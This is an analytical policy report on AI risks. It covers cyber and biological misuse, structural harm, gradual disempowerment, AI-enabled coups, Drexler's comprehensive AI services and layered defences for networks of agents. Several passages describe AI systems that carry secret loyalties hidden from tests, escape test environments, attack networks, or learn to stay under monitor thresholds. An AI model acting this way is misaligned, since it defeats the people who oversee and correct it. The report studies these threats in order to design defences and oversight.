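Both networks were undefended and the model started with access to them, so the tests left out two parts of a real attack: gaining access and getting past the people trying to stop it. The results are better evidence about the risk to a school with no security staff than to a bank. But on shorter cyber tasks, AISI found that the length of task models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

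The results of a trial with human attackers were less alarming. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to half of 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The tools mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed whole attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Half the people with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down.

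The newest models in this trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older than the models that completed AISI's company attack. The trial also measured how much an assistant helps a person, whereas AISI let the model attack by itself. If models become better at running attacks unaided, the attacker's skill will matter less, and a trial of assisted novices could understate the danger.

### Restricting AI or preparing for it

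Governments and developers can guard against misuse by limiting who gets dangerous AI capabilities, which is called nonproliferation. They can also build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, wherever it starts. Money and political attention spent on one are often unavailable for the other.

*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) discusses Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI is a normal technology. According to their reply, Thompson agrees about jobs but not about safety. AI can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee, and Thompson thinks this could justify "extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products considered too dangerous. He does not specify what the regulations would be.

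Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions would have to keep growing. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. They think AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. A government trying to keep a capability scarce would have to license models and restrict open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

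Kapoor and Narayanan prefer the approach that worked for the internet. When worms began to spread through networks, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws faster than people can. Attackers can use them for free, but defenders can often use them better because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that language models may continue this trend. However, a fuzzer only finds flaws, while Mythos Preview also carried out the 32 steps of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will not be smooth and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

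The two sides may be closer on immediate policy than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan see value in testing models before release if it gives defenders time. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies, legislators and companies to act together, which the US federal government does badly. This seriously weakens their case, because a company can withhold a model today, while defences offer no protection until someone funds them.

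### The months a restriction gains

The time a restriction gains depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch also reports that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January. The real lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two.

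Suppose a developer withholds a model as soon as it has a dangerous capability, and defenders start work the same day. If their defence takes *D* months and open-weight models catch up after *L* months, society is exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if the defence is ready first. The table uses invented but plausible values of *D*. Its six-month column is close to Epoch's estimate of the lag for cyber capabilities, and its twelve-month column allows for the possible underestimate.

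| Defence and assumed time to build it | Months exposed if the capability is open from the start | Months exposed with a six-month lag | Months exposed with a twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a widely used program (3 months) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure a hospital's network (18 months) | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Develop and supply a new vaccine (36 months) | 36 | 30 | 24 |

A six-month restriction fully protects only the program that its makers can fix quickly. In the slower cases, it shortens the exposure by six months. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a few months cannot replace a defence, but those months could still be worth a great deal if one attack might kill millions. To finish in time, even with a six-month lag, the vaccine's developers would need to start 30 months before the dangerous capability appeared, when nobody could be sure that it would.

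The calculation favours restrictions because it assumes that nobody steals the model or gets around its safeguards. It also uses a lag that Epoch measured for cyber capabilities, and the lag in biology could differ. A specialised tool that is already open-source has no lag, so withholding a language model does not stop an expert from getting that tool.

### Applying the software argument to biology

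Kapoor and Narayanan say that the same analysis applies to biology, where an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. This part of their argument is persuasive because these measures work no matter where the attacker got the knowledge. But screening limits who can obtain dangerous materials, so it is itself a form of nonproliferation, and it depends on the kind of chokepoint that they distrust for controlling AI.

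The comparison with software is much weaker for recovery. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. An RNA biologist writing for War on the Rocks (2026) warns that adversaries can design and deploy engineered threats in weeks, while traditional countermeasures can take years. The biologist helped to design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and is asking Congress for more mRNA research money, so has an interest in the argument. "Weeks" seems far too short for beginners, since 94% of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks, but it might be realistic for a well-equipped state laboratory.

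*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND report by Aveggio and colleagues, who conclude that biology currently favours the attacker. The Belfer Center describes biological risks as increasingly a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks. That description fits the evidence here, because governments can control some of the physical supplies, as they can with nuclear weapons, but the knowledge spreads almost as easily as software. The case for holding back a model is stronger when the danger is biological, because defences take longer to build and deaths cannot be reversed.

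### What to fund and how to check it

Work should start first on the defences that take longest to build. In biology these include disease surveillance, screening before DNA synthesis and better enforcement of existing controls on materials. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes all three. Drawing on a series of crisis exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) also recommend biological early warning in *Infinite Potential*, along with monitoring of how AI capabilities spread. Surveillance would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if the feared AI capability never appeared.

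In computer security, the urgent job is to strengthen weak defenders, such as schools and hospitals, before open-weight models catch up. Finding their security flaws may be cheap. AISI reports that a model found a five-step attack on the institute's own cloud systems for less than £150, and that routine review would probably have missed it. Schools and hospitals would still need people to fix the flaws, so grants that pay only for finding them would leave these institutions little safer.

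Specialised biological tools need assessment before open release, because nobody can recall a file once others have downloaded it. RAND's planned observatory would track new tools and give their developers a way to assess the risk themselves. Funders should also pay for laboratory trials that use current models and include participants with some training. METR notes that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release schedules, so developers are unlikely to run enough of them on their own initiative.

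Catastrophic attacks are rare, so the absence of one would be weak evidence that these measures were working. Funders could compare how long hospitals take to install an important security fix with how long open-weight models currently take to match the leading closed models. If installation takes nine months and open-weight models catch up in six, the programme is failing, whatever else it has achieved. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which should show whether those defences stop the newest models. To test DNA screening, authorised testers could place suspicious orders and count how many the suppliers catch. Surveillance teams could measure how quickly they detect a simulated outbreak.

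Funders could also use new laboratory trials to decide when to spend more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. No trial has tested this judgement, but a funder could decide now how much more to spend on biological defences, and on which projects, if a trial found uplift that large.

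## Planning for structural harm and concentrated power before general agents exist

Narrow AI tools may be enough to cause structural harm, which has no single culprit, and to help a government entrench itself. Keeping dangerous models away from criminals does not prevent either of these.

### How harm arises without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system malfunctioned. Often, changing that person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, because incentives would push someone else into a similar choice. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

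Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies travelled by rail on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but the timetables may have helped push governments into a general war while they thought they were defending themselves. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

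In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, software made the decisions. According to a report US market regulators published that September, a fund wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and, because their owners did not want to hold large positions, quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. Prices kept falling until an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which they began to recover.

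Each rule made sense by itself. Tying sales to volume normally stops a large order from moving the price, and a short-term trader has good reason to limit its holdings. A price limit in the fund's program would probably have helped, but another large seller could still have left one out. The pause worked because it applied to everyone. The example is imperfect because US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that they said contributed to the crash. Still, the programs could only trade, so joint failures of this kind do not depend on general agents.

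Competition can also make an individual AI system more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

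Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most serious example involves nuclear weapons. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and even a defensive government would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis. The tracking would need only narrow tools that collect and analyse data, and the war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

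### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of structural risk to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system tried to seize it. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. As AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them.

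The economic part of the argument requires the most general AI. A narrow tool may replace workers in one occupation, but those workers can look for jobs in others. For people as a whole to stop earning wages, AI has to outcompete them at nearly every kind of work. A general agent or a very large collection of AI services might do this. Partial losses could come much sooner. If a narrow tool can replace a union's members, the union can no longer strike effectively, even if total employment looks healthy. Employment still looks ordinary, so the economic argument remains largely a forecast.

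Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. Narrow AI tools can take over some surveillance and paperwork, but replacing most of an army or a civil service would require something close to general capability.

AI needs the least further progress to change culture, because language models already write, give advice and keep people company. But the more worrying cultural change depends on economic transformation. Societies have always needed customs that keep people alive and able to work, because a society without them would lose out to others. If machines did the work, customs that were bad for people could spread without making a society less competitive.

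Losses in each area can worsen losses in the others. Workers who lose their wages have less money for parties, unions and newspapers, so governments face less resistance when they favour automation. Both changes are easier when people find it normal to hand decisions to AI. Because of this feedback, an objection that defeats only the economic part of the argument may not defeat the whole.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose influence. If progress stopped at narrow tools, some occupations would suffer and some governments would become more repressive, but most institutions would still need people. The extreme version of gradual disempowerment therefore depends on AI systems whose capabilities are general at least when taken together.

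### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, argues that people would stay rich because they would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition among easily copied systems might drive wages down to the systems' running costs, and governments could tax any surplus. The notes acknowledge that a small fraction of people would own most of the wealth, but call this power concentration rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

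Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing, unlike a worker who loses her savings but can still earn a living. The critic correctly answers that owners already depend on the state, but far more people would then depend on it for their entire income.

Most people could fall far behind without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. The bottom 90% receive 70% of the wages and 20% of the capital income, which comes to 42 + 8 = 50. Automation then doubles total income to 200 but cuts wages to 20, leaving 180 in capital income. If the bottom 90% receive the same percentages of each as before, their income is still 14 + 36 = 50, but their share of the total has fallen from a half to a quarter. Wages have fallen from 60% of the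 economy to 10%, so a general strike would threaten much less of it.

The critic also expects human consumers to keep culture in check, because even if AI systems produce most of it, people with money will choose what to consume. Defenders answer that culture shapes what people want. Anonymous accounts run by people with very little money can already influence the views of billionaires.

The two sides disagree most about whether those at the top would lose power. The critic cannot see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose it if their systems did what they wanted. There are few of them, they could make agreements, and truthful AI advisers would warn them. The critic guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times more likely than a future in which everyone loses power even though the alignment problem has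 been solved. Defenders respond that formal authority can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Others object that English kings did not lose power peacefully, and that one was executed. The critic seems to me to have the better case here, at least for rulers who can still switch their systems off.

The critic finds one version more convincing, in which around 20 developers in several rival blocs compete to sell AI that does not seek power but is slightly misaligned. Users come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and people who refuse to use such systems fall behind. The critic still doubts that mild misalignment would last for years while vast numbers of AI systems worked on fixing it.

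The most important objection for a funder is that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and AI may help solve it. This is a good reason not to design institutions for a fully automated economy now, but a weaker reason to delay laws on income support or police use of AI. Once automation has made workers and officials easier to replace, they will have less power to insist on such laws.

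### Rulers and the people they need

No ruler can police a country or collect its taxes alone. Officials can resign or leak documents, soldiers can refuse to fire, and workers can strike. Executives face similar limits, since they usually need engineers to carry out a reckless plan. Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation rulers and executives need.

An illegal order is more likely to be blocked when it needs the cooperation of more people. Suppose it needs *n* people, each of whom independently has a 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The chance that everybody complies is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 0.004% with 1,000 people and about 61% with 50. In reality, people influence one another and a single refusal rarely stops a government, but replacing most of the people still removes most of the chances for someone to refuse.

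The most careful evidence on a narrow AI tool comes from China and predates today's language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with facial recognition purchases identified in a database of nearly three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

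It was harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because agencies bought more of it where unrest had already occurred. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that makes protests more likely, since officials cannot control it. In prefectures where agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half. AI that schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies had bought made no detectable difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

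The design is limited because the location of the AI, unlike the weather, was not effectively random. The estimate of a quarter is also significant only at the 10% level in two of the four main versions of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues show that a tool that only recognises faces can make a government somewhat less vulnerable to protest and reduce its need for police on the street, but they do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

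They also found that repression helped the industry. Firms that won a first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. Much of this software was for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to import it from China after unrest at home. These imports coincide with wider declines in the quality of institutions, but that does not show that the imports cause them.

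### Persuasion

Governments and companies may also use AI to win people's consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports persuasion experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and collaborators elsewhere released the experiments in June 2026 and have since extended them. In the political experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

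The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they had not improved significantly.

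AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

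In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the effect of AI on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. One conversation is therefore unlikely to keep a government in power. An assistant that people consult every day might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test that.

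The participants were also paid, and many voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues say AI persuasion could still concentrate power in two ways. Rich campaigns and governments could get the best systems first, and even with equal access, the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so the effect depends heavily on who gets access and on what terms.

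### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens if a small group no longer needs other people's help to take over a state. An AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leaders instead of its rules. AI systems could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. For example, a developer could train a military system to obey the law in every test but obey the developer in a crisis. A few people might also have exclusive access to superhuman help with strategy, weapons or hacking. Davidson and his co-authors think that heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely plotters, even in established democracies.

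This danger requires much more capable AI than facial recognition. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* specifies systems that surpass top human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power. These systems could fall short of a general agent because they would not have to be good at everything. But to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, they would have to do long and varied work without supervision, which is close to what defines a general agent. The report analyzes a possible threat and, unlike the work on unrest and persuasion, is not based on a measured effect.

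### How general agents would change these risks

General agents would make most of these dangers worse, so a funder would be mistaken to discount them by *p*, the probability that transformation comes first.

| Danger | What narrow tools or services could do | What general agents would add |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures | Cause a market to crash within minutes | Connect markets, networks and weapons, so that a failure spreads further |
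| Loss of bargaining power | Replace workers in some occupations | Take the other jobs that displaced workers would move to |
| Repression | Identify protesters with fewer police | Replace officials and soldiers who might refuse orders |
| Persuasion | Shift opinions in single conversations | Plan and run long campaigns without staff |
| Coups | Help with one part of a plot, such as hacking | Supply a loyal workforce for the whole plot |

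Exclusive access to general agents could be most dangerous if they arrive before economic transformation. If a company develops such an agent and uses it only internally for a year, its leaders and perhaps its government would have a capability that courts, legislators and rivals lack. Slow diffusion would prolong this advantage, although it would also delay mass unemployment.

If narrow tools transform the economy first, structural harm and concentrated power will probably cause serious damage before misaligned general agents can. That order also gives more warning, because people can study milder versions of these harms, such as the use of facial recognition after protests, and correct their mistakes. However, the warning helps only if the people who receive it still have enough power to act on it.

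### Practical priorities and signs of failure

Checks on government use of AI should begin with purchases. Beraja and colleagues could study Chinese police only because the finance ministry kept a database of contracts. Governments should publish what their security agencies buy, require a legislature to approve new uses, and leave some decisions, such as arrests, to officials who have a legal right to refuse. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. These checks should be considered a failure if surveillance spending jumps without a vote in the quarter after a protest, or if an agency automates a task and nobody outside its leadership can stop the system.

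Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most advanced systems with several groups, and governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. But there is also a case for withholding models that could help an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to give courts, auditors and legislators, including those in the opposition, supervised access without releasing the model to everyone. If the delay between a developer's internal use of a model and these bodies' access to it keeps growing, the compromise is failing. Governments can test how much they depend on a supplier by having an agency switch to another one in a drill. Outside testers could also ask popular models to argue both sides of a political dispute. If a model argues much better for one side, that would be a warning about its supplier's influence.

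Rules also need public bodies that can enforce them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider regulators' lack of resources and competence the biggest practical obstacle to dealing with structural risk within a country, and they want social scientists and historians to work on it alongside engineers. Funders could pay for such teams and for exercises in which regulators watch many automated systems interact and practise pausing them. One measure of success is how long regulators take to explain a failure that several systems cause together. They took almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash. If they still take that long when firms replace their models every few months, their findings will describe systems that are no longer in use.

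Displaced workers will need income as well as retraining, and in the longer term perhaps a share of the capital that replaces them. Retraining has failed if, two years later, participants earn no more than similar workers who did not take part. Income support is harder to judge. In the invented economy above, most people's income stayed the same while their share of the total halved, so a government that tracked only household income would miss the change. Governments should also track that share, and how much of people's income a legislature could cancel in a single budget.

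## Checking whether a world of AI services still needs alignment work

Much of the research on preventing misalignment has assumed a single powerful agent with long-term goals. If many limited services could do everything such an agent could, a funder might reasonably ask whether this research is still worth paying for. The answer depends on whether developers would build only services or go on to build agents too, and on what happens when many services work together.

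### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019) describes general intelligence without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of bounded services does the work instead. His main example is translation. A translation service takes in one text, produces another and stops. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology than any person would make it better at translating, but the task doesn't reward it for making plans about the world outside the text.

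The collection becomes general because one of the services is the development of new services. Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every kind of human task, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better model architectures. No single tool has to do all of these tasks, just as no single team does them all now. AI progress could speed up further AI progress very quickly without any system that rewrites itself, so an intelligence explosion could happen even if economic transformation comes first.

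Customers in a world of AI services could still order an agent. Drexler sees agents as one type of product among many, and expects useful ones to have stable abilities and a defined job. He sees little reason to build a general agent that modifies itself, because services could provide the same benefits at lower risk.

### The problems it removes and the ones it leaves

An agent with open-ended goals has reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any long-term goal, but a translation service that finishes in a second gains nothing from either. With services, developers also wouldn't need to write down a complete account of human values. A superintelligent agent ordered to cure cancer might steal supplies or kidnap test subjects unless its instructions ruled that out. In Drexler's version, separate systems would model cells, propose experiments and compare budgets,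 while doctors, regulators and patients kept their present roles.

Drexler even expects strong optimisation, which people usually treat as a danger, to improve safety. Just as engineers who tune a race car for speed leave no room for passengers, training that penalises a system for side effects and for using computing power should strip out abilities the task does not need. This works only if developers choose to impose those penalties. Drexler also wants independent systems to criticise each other's proposals. He thinks they could avoid collusion, partly because a system with fixed behaviour cannot negotiate with another or adapt to its purposes.

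Drexler does not claim that AI services solve alignment. A comprehensive set of services would include building dangerous agents, and he expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services might combine into something that behaves like an agent even though nobody designed it to. Services could also harm people who welcome them. His example is the chatbot XiaoIce, whose developers trained it partly to make conversations last as long as possible.

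He hopes that superintelligent advice and security services would already exist when general agents arrive, and could contain them. But defenders would need time to build those services, and critics point out that a group that could seize power by building an agent first would have a strong reason not to wait.

### Whether developers would stop at services

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern rejects an older and stricter proposal, in which an AI system only classifies or predicts and a human approves and carries out every action. He argues that such tools would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act for themselves and learn how to learn. For example, a trading firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that did not, and a system that can run its own experiments can collect the data it lacks. *Tools want to become agents* adds a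 narrower argument about planning tools. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the tool itself in charge, because it is one of the most effective resources available.

These arguments are stronger against pure tools than against CAIS, which allows a service to act, for instance by driving a car to a destination the passenger chose. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) clarifies the difference by measuring agency by the range and time horizon of a system's goals, regardless of what the system knows. By that measure, a program that works on one piece of software for a day and then stops is only slightly more of an agent than a translator. A service can therefore work with a lot of independence without being an agent that plans for the next decade.

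The same post considers the idea that intelligence is hard to build and agency is easy. This supports Drexler's claim that the two are separable, but also means that anyone with a very capable service could easily turn it into an agent. Some people would want to, since a person who wants more money has no natural point at which to stop the system that earns it. Drexler concedes that money-maximising agents would be particularly difficult to deal with.

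*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI laboratories are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It also argues that training for effectiveness produces agent-like behaviour whether or not developers want it, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. CAIS relies on the boundaries of the task for safety, and o1 crossed them to finish its task, although the episode does not show that o1 had long-term goals.

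In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) broadly agrees with Drexler that services will become superhuman in many ways before any single system does. But he thinks it more likely than Drexler does that they will converge on something like one goal-directed agent. If he is right, CAIS might be a good description of the early years but not of the dangerous period.

One reason to expect convergence is that an integrated system may work better. Services that pass work to one another can lose context at each handover, and their errors accumulate. If a job needs 20 services and each does its part correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job comes out right only about 67% of the time. A system that handles the whole job might catch an early mistake. Drexler answers that complex work always needs specialised parts, and that hiding them inside one system only makes them harder to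 inspect. Separate services can also check each other, so how they compare with an integrated system depends on how many errors those checks catch.

Other critics doubt that anyone can safely divide intelligence among separate services. In their view, either the services are too limited to do the hardest thinking, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. Drexler replies that even designing an AI system can be a bounded task, with a fixed budget and deadline. Those bounds limit the resources used to design the new system, but they don't obviously limit what it can do.

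Competition could also remove the human checks. Drexler accepts that in markets and on battlefields, the need for speed will favour giving AI control of tactical decisions. He thinks strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and a leader in a hurry could still choose among excellent options proposed by AI. He also expects leaders to want to keep their authority. This is plausible for a president, but fast tactical decisions can leave leaders with few strategic choices, as the mobilisation timetables of 1914 may have done. Leaders who always choose from options written by AI also have less control than they appear to.

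### What language models changed

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. After GPT-4 came out, he conceded that this breadth significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general system would be needlessly complex. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Worse, a language model with no goals of its own can act like a system that has them if the prompt leads it to.

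Other parts of the model have held up better. Developers can still separate learning from use by training a model and then deploying a fixed version. They use AI to generate training data and feedback, which automates some of their research without any system rewriting itself. Companies adapt general models to narrow roles. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

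Drexler has kept the central idea. He wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in June 2025 that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* again rejects the idea that transformation needs a breakthrough in "self" improvement, and proposes keeping control through "agency architectures", which organise AI systems much as an institution organises its staff. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* criticises his recent work for saying too little about when people would still want agents and how such a world could fail.

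Today's coding agents only partly fit the 2019 picture of AI services. Each does a specific job, but one general model does the planning, and the user may let the agent run for hours or start other agents. The limits on a service now come mostly from its prompts, permissions and budgets, which a developer or customer can change in an afternoon. People setting safety priorities therefore cannot assume that today's AI services will stay limited.

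### General capability from a network

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, cite CAIS as a precedent for patchwork AGI, in which only the network of agents as a whole is general. A coordinating agent might send a request to whichever agent has the most suitable skills or tools. If no agent can do the job, the coordinator splits it into parts and delegates each one. The group can then get around limits that would stop any one member, such as how much text it can process at once or which databases it can open. Businesses have a financial reason to use such networks, because a top model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

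In the paper's example, four AI agents produce a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. None of the agents in the example could have produced the report alone, though a single strong model with search and coding tools could probably do so today. Patchwork AGI would require the same kind of combination across nearly all the cognitive tasks people do.

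Agents built by different companies also need common protocols for exchanging information and requests. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI systems to data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. If connecting agents remains expensive, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse and general capability to arrive later. If standards cut the cost to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. Slow diffusion would therefore delay patchwork AGI, but not the development of a general agent in a laboratory.

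There may be no clear moment when general AI arrives, because no single developer owns the network or tests it as a whole. The network could gain skills gradually as more agents join, or a better coordinating program could suddenly make the existing agents much more capable together, without anyone releasing a new model. The network might not need a central coordinator, since agents could find and buy one another's skills. It might also include people who do narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives.

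Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs to watch:

- groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across many kinds of thinking;
- the hardest task that the best groups can complete keeps getting harder;
- new combinations of agents produce new abilities more often;
- a stable cluster forms whose members exchange large amounts of information, especially if it also gathers resources and suddenly gets better at solving problems.

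These signs are sensible but hard to measure. To measure the first, evaluators need to know what each agent can do alone and would have to keep testing as the agents changed. Measuring the last requires records from many companies, and agents can copy themselves, disappear or create others during the analysis. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking trends as well as thresholds, since the change may be continuous.

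### Four layers of defence and their costs

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence because they expect any single measure to fail sometimes. Many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

**Market design** sets the rules for how agents deal with one another. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Each would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work. Automatic circuit breakers could slow or halt trading, much as the exchange's pause did in the 2010 flash crash. The main drawback is that these controls can make agents less useful. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so is also a possible route for harm. Human approval of important actions slows business down and may become impossible at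 high volumes. Safety checks also take computing power and time, so agents that run them could lose customers to agents that don't. A safety certificate that lets the safer agents charge more might prevent this, if buyers care about it and the certifier can estimate the risk.

**The safety of each agent** includes alignment, resistance to malicious prompts and a reliable way to switch the agent off. Switching off one agent does not stop work it has already delegated to others, so the system must track every task that an agent hands on. Developers would pay for repeated certification as tests improve. Strict containment of an individual agent may not be fully achievable, and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings cannot yet replace tests of its behaviour.

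**Monitoring** looks for dangerous behaviour that the rules did not anticipate. Agents that are not general can still do harm together, as many of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Monitors would need trained staff, detailed logs, and AI systems fast enough to follow the traffic. Those systems might be weaker than the ones they watch, and researchers do not yet know how safe that is. Tomašev and colleagues also want some alarm thresholds kept secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. But an honest company could then find its agents halted without knowing which rule they broke.

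Regulation provides liability, insurance and common standards from outside the market. A court could treat a group of agents like a corporation, holding the group responsible when no single member caused the harm. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents. Compliance would burden small companies most unless the rules allowed for their size. Central enforcement is also a target, because powerful people or the agent network itself could capture the body that runs the identity register and circuit breakers, then disable these safeguards or use them against others.

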